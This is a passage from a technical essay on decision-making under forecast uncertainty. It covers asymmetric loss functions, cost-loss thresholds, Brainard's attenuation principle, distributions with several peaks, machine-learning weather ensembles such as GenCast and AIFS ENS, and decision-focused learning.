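- Proposition 2: without normality, the best forecast still has the form $\mu_t+\alpha_t$, and $\alpha_t$ depends only on $L$ and the conditional moments of order two and higher, which describe the spread, the lopsidedness and the heaviness of the tails.

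The proof takes a few lines. Write the outcome as $\mu_t+\xi$, where $\xi$ is its deviation from the mean, and the forecast as $\mu_t+\alpha$. The error is then $\xi-\alpha$, because the mean cancels. So

$$\mathbb{E}_t[L(y-\hat y)]=\mathbb{E}_t[L(\xi-\alpha)],$$

and the best $\alpha$ can depend only on $L$ and on how $\xi$ is distributed.

If $\xi$ has the same distribution in every situation, the mean forecast plus a fixed correction is the best action for any cost of this kind. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) uses this case, with demand that is a linear function of the features plus noise, and the best order is the linear forecast plus a fixed quantile of the noise. If the spread or shape of the noise changes between situations, the best correction also changes for at least one cost function of this kind. It can still stay the same for a particular cost, as it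 does for symmetric costs when the noise is symmetric with a single peak.

Christoffersen and Diebold solve for the correction under two asymmetric costs. The first, linlin loss, charges $a$ per unit when the outcome exceeds the forecast and $b$ per unit when it falls short. It is the newsvendor cost under another name, with $a=u$ and $b=v$, and for normal noise it gives the same answer:

$$\hat y_t=\mu_t+\sigma_t\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right).$$

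The second, linex loss, comes from a 1974 paper by Varian on assessing the value of real estate:

$$L(e)=b\,\big[\exp(ae)-ae-1\big].$$

With $a>0$, the cost grows roughly in a straight line when the forecast is too high and exponentially when it is too low. For a normal outcome, $\mathbb{E}_t[\exp(a(y-\hat y))]=\exp\!\big(a(\mu_t-\hat y)+a^2\sigma_t^2/2\big)$. Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero makes the exponent zero, which gives

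$$\hat y_t=\mu_t+\frac{a}{2}\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The linlin correction is proportional to the standard deviation, and the linex correction to the variance. At the ferry terminal, going from a calm day to a windy one multiplies the linlin correction by 6 and the linex correction by 36. Knowing that a forecast should err on the high side is therefore not enough to set the correction, which also depends on how the loss grows with the error.

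Christoffersen and Diebold also compared the best forecast with the bare mean and with a forecast that uses the long-run average variance in place of $\sigma_t^2$. The best forecast always has the lowest expected cost, but neither of the other two beats the other throughout. For linex loss the three expected costs are:

| Forecast | Expected linex cost |
|---|---|
| Best correction, $\mu_t+a\sigma_t^2/2$ | $b\,a^2\sigma_t^2/2$ |
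| Fixed correction, $\mu_t+a\bar\sigma^2/2$ | $b\,[\exp(a^2(\sigma_t^2-\bar\sigma^2)/2)+a^2\bar\sigma^2/2-1]$ |
| No correction, $\mu_t$ | $b\,[\exp(a^2\sigma_t^2/2)-1]$ |

With $a=b=1$ and an average variance $\bar\sigma^2=1$, the bare mean has a lower expected loss than the fixed correction whenever the current variance is below about 0.48. At twice the average variance, the expected loss is 1.00 for the correction based on the current variance, 1.15 for the fixed correction and 1.72 for the bare mean, so the fixed correction gets most of the benefit when the noise is large. The lunch stall follows the same pattern for linlin loss.

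An earlier version of the paper, Christoffersen and Diebold (1994), applied the method to a GARCH(1,1) process, a standard model of financial returns in which a large shock raises the variance of the next one. Past values of the series don't help predict its mean, so the best forecast under squared error is the same number every period. Under an asymmetric loss, the best forecast changes from period to period because it also depends on the variance, which past values do help predict. Someone who tested the series for predictability using squared error would conclude that it was unpredictable.

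The second limit on Granger's result is harder to remove. If the cost depends on the outcome and the forecast separately, the mean no longer cancels, and the correction may depend on $\mu_t$ as well as on the noise. Christoffersen and Diebold handle this case approximately. They take a quadratic function of the conditional mean and variance and choose its coefficients to minimise the average cost over a long simulated series. Granger (1999) returned to the question in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, thirty years after his first paper on it. He concluded that forecasts based on conditional means are optimal only in a very limited class of situations, and that the econometrician generally needs to provide the whole conditional distribution.

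### Decisions with a threshold

Many decisions offer no quantity to adjust. A fruit grower either protects the orchard against frost tonight or doesn't. Meteorologists analyse such choices with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the frost comes. Without protection, a frost causes a loss $L$. If the probability of frost is $p$, going without protection costs $pL$ on average, so the grower should protect when

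$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

The shop owner's rule of calling the assistant when the chance of a queue exceeds 60/200 is the same rule.

Take a grower who would lose 1,000 to a frost and can prevent it for 30, so that the threshold is 3%. The forecast for the night's minimum is 3 degrees, with normal errors:

| Standard deviation of the forecast error | Chance of frost | Expected cost without protection | Cost with protection |
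|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.1% | 1.35 | 30 |
| 4 degrees | 23% | 227 | 30 |

The plug-in action is to do nothing on both nights, because the forecast of 3 degrees is above freezing. This is right on the first night but has an expected regret of 197 on the second. The rule is equivalent to protecting whenever the forecast is less than 1.88 standard deviations above zero, which means below 1.9 degrees on the predictable night and below 7.5 degrees on the unpredictable one. A single trigger temperature for all nights has the same weakness as the stall's fixed buffer.

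More noise can also make protection the worse choice. Suppose someone else faces a forecast of −1 degree, and protection costs 70% of the possible loss. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of frost is 84%, so protection is worth the cost. With a standard deviation of 4, the chance is only 60%, so it isn't. Wider noise moves the probability towards 50% from either side, and this changes the decision only if the probability crosses the threshold, which is 70% here.

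The few published estimates suggest that real thresholds tend to be low. Richardson lists ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At ratios like these, people should often take precautions against an event that probably won't happen, and they can't tell when to do so from a forecast of only the most likely or average outcome.

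Richardson measured how much this matters using the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours, for the winter of 2001–02. He defined a forecast's value as the saving it brings over knowing only how often the event happens, as a share of the saving from a perfect forecast. A single run of the weather model provided up to 40% of the possible value to users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3, but nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The centre also runs the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs with rain gives a probability. When each user acted at the probability threshold best for their own costs, the probabilities were worth more than the single run to every user, and they helped a much wider range of users. A single run is one scenario rather than an average, so this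 differs slightly from comparing a mean with a distribution.

The rule $p>C/L$ needs reliable probabilities, meaning that frost occurs on about 20% of the nights when its forecast probability is 20%. It also needs enough forecast runs to estimate small probabilities. In Richardson's idealised calculation for an event with a frequency of 5%, increasing the number of runs from 10 to 50 helped users in general, while further increases mainly helped those with low $C/L$.

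Because the decision depends on one probability, a forecast can be excellent overall and poor for a particular grower. In *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared temperature forecasts for Europe in 2021 from a conventional weather model and a machine-learning one, using 50 scenarios from each. They simulated growers who chose by scenario averaging. A crop died below a threshold temperature and was safe three degrees above it, and the cost changed linearly in between.

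On a standard score for whole distributions, the two models did about equally well. They differed in how well the growers' expected costs matched their actual costs. The machine-learning model did better for crops with low threshold temperatures, but its advantage shrank or reversed as the threshold rose. The growers' actual costs generally followed the same pattern. Raeth and Ludwig had found no published cost functions for such tasks and wrote their own, so the sizes of the differences depend on their choices. The ranking changed for a more general reason, because a forecast has to be accurate where the cost curves of the two actions cross.

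### When the action sets the size of the noise

In all the cases so far, the noise comes from outside and the decision-maker responds to it. When a larger action also brings larger noise, relying on the mean alone can lead to the wrong action, even if the cost is quadratic and the noise is symmetric. The economist William Brainard showed this for government policy in 1967.

Suppose a grower wants to raise the temperature of a greenhouse by exactly 10 degrees, and the cost is the square of the miss. Each unit of fuel raises it by $b$ degrees, where $b$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 because the stove draws differently from night to night. Burning $a$ units gives a rise of $ba$, with mean $a$ and standard deviation $0.5a$. The expected cost is the squared miss of the average plus the variance:

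$$\mathbb{E}[(ba-10)^2]=(a-10)^2+0.25\,a^2.$$

The plug-in action is to burn 10 units, which would hit the target exactly if $b$ were always 1.

| Units of fuel | Squared miss of the average | Variance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 20.25 | 21.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 7 | 9 | 12.25 | 21.25 |

The first unit of restraint costs 1 in accuracy and saves 4.75 in variance. The best action is 8 units, and the expected regret of the plug-in action is 5. The grower deliberately aims for an average rise of 8 degrees when the target is 10. In general, for a target $T$ and an effect $b$ with mean $\bar b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$,

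$$a^*=\frac{T}{\bar b}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_b/\bar b)^2}.$$

Certainty equivalence fails here because $(ba-10)^2$ contains the term $a^2b^2$, in which the action multiplies the squared random quantity. Independent outside noise, such as the weather, adds the same variance to every row of the table, so 8 units stays best. For this one decision, it doesn't matter whether $b$ varies from night to night or is a fixed number that the grower hasn't learned yet.

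In the greenhouse, acting on the most likely value is a mistake even though the costs are symmetric and $b$ can be too, because the grower's own action widens the distribution of outcomes. This is an exception to otherwise sound advice from Federal Reserve economists. Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025) write in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* that the most likely outlook is typically a good guide for policy if the risks around it are symmetric, but is not sufficient if either the outcomes or the losses are lopsided.

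Central bankers know the result as Brainard's attenuation principle. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) works it out in a small model where next period's inflation $\pi_{t+1}$, measured from its target, depends on current inflation, the interest rate $i_t$ and a random shock:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\rho\,\pi_t-b\,i_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

If the bank knows $\rho$ and $b$ and minimises the expected square of inflation, it should set $i_t=(\rho/b)\,\pi_t$ however large the shocks are. If $\rho$ and $b$ are uncertain and independent, the best rule becomes

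$$i_t=\frac{\bar\rho\,\bar b}{\bar b^2+\sigma_b^2}\,\pi_t.$$

The bank should respond less strongly when it is less sure of its interest rate's effect. Uncertainty about $\rho$ raises the expected cost in this one-period model but doesn't affect the rule, because the interest rate does not multiply $\rho$.

Alan Blinder, a former Federal Reserve vice chair, did much to spread the idea. *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech by Jefferson (2024), quotes his view that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". The effect has limits, though. When the standard deviation is half the mean, the best response is 80% of the plug-in one, and even when the two are equal it is 50%. In *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, Williams (2013) likewise found that the optimal policy still responds strongly to shocks under considerable uncertainty.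 He added that nobody can judge whether a policy is optimal from point forecasts alone. For example, the greenhouse owner's forecast of an 8-degree rise looks like an error to anyone who doesn't know about the variance.

The best action changes again when there is more than one tool. A grower with two stoves, each with an independent effect of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, should burn about 4.4 units in each. The expected cost falls from 20 with one stove to 11.1 with two, because the stoves' errors partly cancel. If one stove's effect were known exactly, the grower should use that one alone, up to its limit. Williams similarly says that central banks should rely on the least uncertain instrument and turn to others only after using it to its fullest extent.

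Brainard himself noted cases where caution is the wrong response. Suppose the weather and the stove are linked, so that the stove draws best on cold, windy nights. Let the weather add $\varepsilon$ degrees, with mean zero. The expected cost gains a term $2a\operatorname{Cov}(b,\varepsilon)$, and the best action is

$$a^*=\frac{10-\operatorname{Cov}(b,\varepsilon)}{1.25}.$$

With a covariance of −3, this is 10.4 units, more than the plug-in answer of 10. A bigger fire now adds the most heat on the nights when it is most needed, so it offsets some of the noise from the weather. Later economists found other exceptions. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, cite work in which uncertainty about how long inflation persists makes a stronger response best.

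Dupraz and colleagues themselves object that the public can foresee a central bank's caution, and that inflation depends partly on what the public expects it to be. The greenhouse numbers carry over to a simple version of their model. A shock that everybody sees coming would push inflation 10 units above target, and each unit of interest rate lowers it by $b$. If the public expects inflation to end up $e$ above target, the bank faces a gap of $10+e$. It closes 80% of the gap on average, so the public's expectation is correct only if $e=0.2\,(10+e)$, which gives $e=2.5$. The bank then raises its rate by 80% of 12.5, or 10 units. A bank that the public knows will ignore its doubts about $b$ would raise its rate by the same amount, but the cautious bank's inflation still averages 2.5 above target. Its expected squared miss is 31.25, against 25 for the other bank. Dupraz and colleagues conclude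 that a central bank would often do better to commit itself in advance to ignoring its doubts.

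## Why does noise with several peaks, or a lump at one value, change it?

The buffers at the ferry terminal relied on bell-shaped demand, for which the mean is also the most common outcome. When the noise has several peaks, or a lump at one value, the mean can be an outcome that almost never happens. Forecasting the correct variance as well as the mean then improves some decisions, leaves others unchanged, and can lead to choosing the worst available action.

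### An avalanche down one of two gullies

Some hikers are camping beside a valley path. An avalanche will come down one of two equally likely gullies, which meet the path one kilometre west of the camp (position −1) and one kilometre east of it (position +1). It will bury everything within half a kilometre of where it lands. The mean forecast of its position is 0, the camp, so the plug-in action is to move. Under that forecast, every spot more than half a kilometre from the camp seems equally safe, and the hikers may well choose position +1, where the avalanche buries them with probability one half. If they stay at 0, it misses them whichever gully it takes.

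Suppose the forecaster also reports the variance, which is 1, and the hikers assume a normal distribution. The chance that the avalanche buries each position is then:

| Position | According to the mean forecast | According to the normal distribution | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 24% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The normal distribution has the right mean and variance, but it gives the camp the highest risk of burial on the path. If cliffs block the path beyond −1 and 1, hikers who rely on this distribution will walk to one end or the other and raise their chance of burial from zero to 50%.

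The two peaks matter less for some costs. A rescue hut placed to minimize the average squared distance to the avalanche belongs at 0, because the mean is enough for any quadratic cost. But a rescue team that can search only half a kilometre around its landing point finds nobody if it lands at 0, and finds the victims half the time if it lands in one of the gullies. The team's cost never falls as its error grows, and the noise is symmetric, so the earlier proof that the mean is optimal fails here only because the noise has more than one peak.

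Scenario averaging handles the hikers' problem. Ten draws from the true distribution miss one of the gullies with probability only 1/512, and even when they do, the camp at 0 looks safe.

Networks trained on squared error do predict values in the gap between peaks. In *Beyond the Mean*, Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong an image classifier was on each picture in several standard datasets. On some of these datasets, most pictures were either easy or hard for the classifier, with few in between. A second network, trained with squared error to predict each picture's difficulty, gave values in this middle range.

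Their remedy adds a penalty when the predictions for a batch of cases have a different overall distribution from the true values. On two artificial datasets in which most inputs had two possible answers, one version cut the mismatch from 0.72 to 0.37, where 0 is a perfect match, but the root-mean-square error rose from 2.70 to 3.65. As with the more realistic forecasts of Green and colleagues, each case still gets only one number, so hikers who hear "position 1" have as much reason to camp at −1 as at 0.

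Most of that rise in error is expected when a model predicts by drawing a random sample instead of giving the mean. The squared gap between an outcome and an independent draw from the same distribution has an expected value of twice the variance, so even a perfect model that predicts with a single draw has a root-mean-square error $\sqrt2$ times that of the mean. If the mean's error is 2.70, the single draw's error is 3.82. Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues report an error of 3.82 for a mixture model, a network that outputs a weighted set of bell curves, and attribute it to unstable training. If they scored it on single draws, a perfectly trained model would have had about the same error. The ratio of the two errors in the test by Baattrup and colleagues is also close to $\sqrt2$.

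### Ten seals or none

A supplier stocks pump seals for one factory. In seven months out of ten the factory needs none, and in the other three it overhauls a pump and needs ten. Mean demand is 3, a number the factory never orders. A missing seal costs the supplier 9 and a leftover costs 1, so for any stock $a$ between 0 and 10 the expected cost is

$$0.7\,a+0.3\times 9\,(10-a)=27-2a.$$

Stocking the mean costs 21.0 and stocking ten costs 7.0. A planner who knows that the variance is 21 and assumes normal demand would stock the 90% quantile, $3+1.28\times4.58$, or about 8.9 seals if fractions are allowed, at a cost of about 9.3. Using the variance removes most of the regret, but the factory is still about one seal short at every overhaul.

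If a missing seal also costs 1, the expected cost becomes $3+0.4a$. The best choice is then to stock nothing, which has an expected cost of 3.0, compared with 4.2 for stocking the mean. Knowing the variance doesn't help here, because a normal distribution's median equals its mean whatever its variance.

The expected cost is always a straight line between 0 and 10, so the best stock sits at one end or the other. It jumps from nothing to ten when a missing seal costs more than 7/3 as much as a leftover. With the cost of a leftover fixed at 1:

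| Cost of a missing seal | Best stock | Expected cost | Stock from the normal distribution | Expected cost | Expected cost of stocking the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2.33 | Any from 0 to 10 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 21.0 |
| 15 | 10 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 33.6 |
| 99 | 10 | 7.0 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 210 |

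The shape of the noise makes no difference when a leftover seal costs more than about 2.9 times as much as a missing one. The normal distribution then gives a stock below zero, which in practice means holding none, and that is the right choice. The shape also makes no difference when a missing seal costs 7/3 times as much as a leftover, because every stock up to ten then has the same expected cost, or when it costs about 15 times as much, because the normal quantile is then ten. Above 15 times, the normal distribution gives a stock larger than the factory will ever need. If the planner knows that the factory never needs more than ten and caps the order there, the rest of the shape makes no difference at those ratios either.

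A lump also makes the best action change abruptly when the probability changes slightly. If a missing seal costs 2, the supplier should stock nothing when the chance of no demand is 70% and ten seals when it is 65%, and few suppliers have records good enough to tell 65% from 70%. As with the shop's assistant, though, a mistake near the switching point adds little to the average cost. Stocking ten when the true chance is 70% costs 7 on average instead of 6.

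### Storms that squared error smears

Weather forecasting has the hikers' problem on a global scale, because a forecaster often knows that a storm is coming without knowing exactly where it will strike. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of four villages, each equally likely, and leave the other three dry. Adding up the squared errors over the villages gives:

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
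|---|---|
| 10 mm in every village | 1,200 |
| No rain anywhere | 1,600 |
| 40 mm in one village, the others dry | 2,400 |

The mean forecast of 10 mm everywhere has the lowest error, but it never comes true. If the drains can handle 30 mm, villages relying on this forecast have no reason to put up flood barriers, although one of them is certain to flood. Barriers cost 5 per village and a flood costs 100, so acting on the mean costs the villages 100 in total, while protecting all four would cost 20.

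The variance of the rain in each village is 300. A normal distribution with that variance gives a 12% chance of more than 30 mm, but the true chance is 25%. Under the cost-loss rule, this error changes the decision only when barriers cost between 12% and 25% of the flood loss.

Meteorologists call the reason for the sharp forecast's bad score the double penalty. Squared error charges a misplaced storm once for the place it hit and again for the place where the forecaster put it. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) models the effect with an outcome $Y$ that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecast $X$ that has mean 0, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcome. Expanding the square gives

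$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2]=\sigma^2-2\rho\,\sigma+1,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. When the correlation is 0.5, a model gets its best score, 0.75, by shrinking every feature to half its real size. Features of realistic size score 1.00. Correlation falls as forecasts reach further ahead, so the smoothing gets worse with time.

Small features lose the most. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a weather feature as a wave of amplitude $A$ with $\ell$ crests around the globe. If the forecast has the right wave but shifts it by an angle $\Delta\theta$, the mean squared error is

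$$A^2\,[1-\cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)].$$

Leaving the wave out gives an error of $A^2/2$, so omission scores better once the shift exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. That threshold is about 33 km for a cluster of thunderstorms with $\ell=200$ and more than 1,300 km for a planetary wave with $\ell=5$. A model that typically misplaces things by 50 km therefore scores best by keeping the planetary wave and dropping the thunderstorms. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* reports that a 50 km shift causes 1,600 times more error for the thunderstorms than for the planetary wave. That figure uses an approximation for small shifts, and the full formula gives about 1,300.

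### From one map to many

The first machine-learning models to rival physics-based forecasts, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, were trained on squared error and had this flaw. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single map with a set of scenarios, which meteorologists call an ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead. Feeding each state back in 30 times gives one 15-day scenario, and starting from new noise gives another. The team trained it on 40 years of weather records and compared its 50-scenario ensembles with those of the same size from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

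Single GenCast scenarios stayed as sharp as real weather maps even 15 days ahead. The average of 50 scenarios was blurry, much like GraphCast's single map, so a user who averages an ensemble before acting loses the information the ensemble adds to a single forecast.

Suppose a storm's centre is equally likely to pass north or south of a wind farm in Europe, bringing a 10-metre-per-second wind from the west if it passes north and from the east if it passes south. The mean of the two wind vectors is zero, so an operator who calculates speed from the mean forecast will expect calm, but the speed will be 10 metres per second either way. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were far too low on average and that GenCast's had almost no such bias.

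They scored each ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For scenarios $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$, one common version is

$$\frac1M\sum_j|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|,$$

and lower is better. The first term rewards scenarios near the outcome, and the second rewards scenarios that differ from one another. In the seal example, scenarios from the true distribution have an expected score of 2.1, and scenarios from the normal distribution with the right mean and variance score 2.7. A forecast that always equals 0 scores 3.0, and one that always equals the mean scores 4.2. Unlike squared error, this score distinguishes the right shape from the wrong one.

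GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time in 2019. Price and colleagues also made an ensemble without any new training by starting GraphCast from many slightly different states of the atmosphere. This ensemble beat ECMWF's on only 27% of the targets, and its scenarios were too alike. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that smoothing shrinks the differences between runs, so the resulting probabilities do not match reality.

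Price and colleagues estimated the benefit to users with Richardson's measure of economic value, which expresses the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one. For users whose precautions cost a twentieth of the loss, GenCast's forecasts of a heat extreme one day ahead had 1.9 times the value of those from ECMWF's ensemble. For tropical cyclones, with precautions costing a hundredth of the loss, GenCast's value was 11% higher than the ensemble's at one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five.

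These figures compare one ensemble with another, so they don't measure what a user gains by switching from a mean forecast to a distribution. Richardson's comparison of a single run with an ensemble comes closer to measuring that. These figures also come from the idealised cost-loss model, not from any real user's accounts. A test on 5,344 wind farms is closer to real use, although it used wind at 10 metres, well below the height of most turbines, and a standard power curve. In that test, GenCast's CRPS for regional wind power was about 20% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble up to two days ahead, and it remained significantly better out to ten days.

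### What forecasters run now

By the end of 2024 ECMWF had a rival method. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained the centre's machine-learning model, AIFS, on a close variant of the CRPS. During training, two or four copies of the network start from the same weather, each with different random noise added inside it, and their forecasts are scored together against what happened. Ten days ahead, single scenarios from this version kept the fine detail that the version trained on squared error had lost. Each step of a scenario takes one run of the network, whereas a diffusion model needs many.

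ECMWF now runs both kinds. The squared-error version, AIFS Single, entered operation on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July with 51 scenarios. ECMWF (2025) argued at the time that the full range of scenarios is much more valuable to users than even an accurate single forecast.

Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS ENS improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%, with the clearest gains in the upper air. Its forecasts of wind near the ground were worse when they checked them against weather stations, and its upper-air scenarios were spread too widely. Its grid is also coarse, at about 30 km. During Storm Hans in April 2025, gauges in the southern Alps recorded up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours. Both ensembles showed early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, AIFS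 ENS by more.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents FGN, a Google DeepMind model that also trains on the CRPS. FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and produced a 15-day scenario eight times faster. Its three-day forecasts of cyclone tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's two-day forecasts. For cyclones, its economic value was higher than GenCast's at almost every cost-loss ratio where either model was useful. The gain was largest at low ratios and long lead times, which matter most for cyclone preparations. For extreme heat, FGN only matched GenCast.

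FGN's training score is computed separately for each place, which could be a serious weakness because a forecast can be right for every place and still wrong about how places vary together. In the village example, exactly one of the four villages floods, so a 25% chance is correct for each. If the regional authority treats the four chances as independent, it will expect two or more floods 26% of the time and none 32% of the time, and it may hire a second rescue team that it doesn't need. FGN avoids most of this problem because a single list of 32 random numbers generates the whole global map, so all places in a scenario vary together. Alet and colleagues tested this on averages and maximums over regions up to 3,828 km across, where FGN scored 8.7% and 7.5% better than GenCast, respectively. They offer an intuition for why the method works but no guarantee that it will.

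In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a paper in *Nature* on the cyclone forecasts of its WeatherNext model, reporting the same gain of about a day in accuracy over earlier models. Since 12 May 2026 ECMWF has run a second version of AIFS ENS, which also supplies cyclone tracks. Users get 52 possible tracks for each storm: 50 scenarios, a control run and the track from AIFS Single. They can compare the share of tracks that pass near a given town with their own cost-loss ratio.

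Adding scenarios doesn't help if they all share the same error. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes forecasts for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, in which both AIFS Single and the AIFS ENS scenarios predicted a weaker storm than the one that occurred. A prototype correction brought the forecasts close to the observed strengthening. An emergency planner who counted the uncorrected scenarios above some wind speed would have underestimated the danger.

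The second version of AIFS Single is in some respects less smooth than the first. Clare, Hahner and colleagues note in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its more realistic behaviour did not lead directly to better verification scores. That is to be expected if those scores resemble squared error.

Distributions matter more as forecasts reach further ahead and single outcomes become unpredictable. On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced an experimental ensemble that runs to six weeks. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that this ensemble matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based one from the second week to the sixth. Its forecast for Christmas week is about 1 °C above normal for most of Europe, which ECMWF warns readers to take as a shift in the odds. A wholesaler who used only that number to decide how much heating fuel to stock would be treating mild weather as certain.

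### Rain that should be exactly zero

Uncertainty about a storm's position can give the distribution of rain several peaks, and the chance of dry weather gives it a lump at zero. An ensemble can have plenty of spread and still miss the lump. Lang and Magnusson found that the first AIFS ENS produced traces of rain or snow in arid regions, typically less than 0.1 mm in six hours, and that the fault was most visible in totals over longer periods.

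Whether such traces matter depends on the decision. Less than 0.4 mm a day will not mislead a farmer who acts only on days with more than 1 mm. But a steady trace of 0.05 mm every six hours adds up to 6 mm over 30 days, so an insurer whose drought policy pays out when a month has less than 5 mm would expect no payout in a month that is certain to be dry.

The second version of AIFS ENS imposes physical limits on its output, such as keeping rain from being negative, and Clare and colleagues report that this reduced the false traces of rain. A limit at zero can create the right kind of distribution, with a lump at zero and a spread of positive amounts. For example, if a network's raw output is normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, replacing every negative value with zero gives an 84% chance of exactly no rain and a 16% chance spread over small amounts.

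The evidence on rain is thinner than on wind or temperature. Price and colleagues and Alet and colleagues both left rain out of their main results because they did not trust the records available for checking it. In *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (September 2026), Google says that AI forecasts of rain are often blurry and describes a model trained on better rain data, from satellites and satellite-borne radar. The model's outputs include the probability of more than 1 mm of rain, which a user can compare directly with a cost-loss ratio. Early in the forecast, the CRPS for rain improved by up to 60% when checked against a satellite dataset, by 30% against a second rain dataset and by 10% against rain gauges. Google had also trained the model on that satellite dataset, so the gain against the gauges is probably the better guide to what a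 user on the ground will notice.

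## Can one well-chosen number replace the whole distribution?

The owner of the lunch stall should make 106.4 lunches on calm days and 138.4 on windy ones. A forecaster who knows the owner's costs could report those two numbers instead of the mean. The owner would treat each one as certain, make that many lunches and so take the optimal action every day without seeing a distribution. The average number of customers is 100 in any weather, so the forecaster has deliberately made 138.4 much too high as a prediction of how many will come.

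### Training on the cost of the decision

Decision-focused learning finds such numbers from past data. Take a predictor $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and write $a_{\text{plug}}(\hat y)$ for the action that would be best if the forecast $\hat y$ were certain to come true. Ordinary training chooses $\theta$ to minimise the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. Decision-focused learning chooses it to minimise what the resulting actions would have cost:

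$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(a_{\text{plug}}(f_\theta(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

As Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) point out in a survey also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, minimising average hindsight regret gives the same $\theta$.

With newsvendor costs, the plug-in action is to order the forecast quantity. Suppose training starts with a forecast of 100 for windy days and adjusts it after each windy day in the records. When demand was above the forecast, one more lunch would have saved 9, so the forecast moves up with a weight of 9. When demand was below it, one fewer lunch would have saved 1, so the forecast moves down with a weight of 1. The forecast settles where downward moves are nine times as frequent as upward ones, which is the 90% quantile, 138.4. On calm days the same process settles at 106.4. The predictor needs wind conditions as an input, but it never estimates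 a standard deviation.

The greenhouse example is similar. Each unit of fuel raises the temperature by 1 degree on average, and the best action for a 10-degree target is to burn 8 units. A grower who takes a forecast $\hat b$ as certain burns $10/\hat b$ units, so the forecaster should report 1.25 degrees per unit to get the grower to burn 8.

Any Saturday forecast above 110 customers makes the shop's owner call the assistant, so forecasts of 111 and 5,000 lead to the same cost. This makes training harder. Most predictors learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little in whichever direction lowers the cost. Raising the Saturday forecast from 100 to 101 leaves the owner working alone at the same cost, so gradient descent has no direction in which to change the parameters.

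Mandi and colleagues sort the remedies into four groups, one of which adds random noise to the predictions during training. In the shop's case, training would scatter trial forecasts around 100, some of them above 110. Those higher forecasts bring in the assistant, which saves 140 on a busy Saturday and wastes 60 on a quiet one. Two Saturdays in five are busy, so the higher forecasts save 20 on average, and training moves the centre of the scatter upwards.

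Training on costs works better than ordinary training when the predictor is too simple to fit the data everywhere, because it makes the forecasts accurate where the choice depends on them. The straight line that Liu fits to the cost of a route is one such predictor. Liu notes that ordinary training learns more efficiently when the predictor can represent the true relationship, since the cost of an action carries less information about the outcome than the outcome itself does.

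Noise also distorts training. Suppose a commuter can choose a train that always takes 30 minutes, or either of two roads whose times average 30 minutes but vary symmetrically and independently. All three have the same expected time, but the train is fastest in hindsight only when both roads are slower than average, which happens one day in four. *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023) shows that training on hindsight regret therefore updates predictions for noisy options more often than predictions for steady ones, which can end up less accurate. When there are too few data, an option that was never the best on any recorded day has little effect on training, even if it would be a good choice on average. The paper proposes three training losses that rely less on single outcomes, and these lowered average hindsight regret on test data in three experimental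 problems.

### How close can the best number come?

Training can at most find the best single number. How good that number is depends on the decision problem. Schutte and colleagues compare three expected costs for a given situation $x$:

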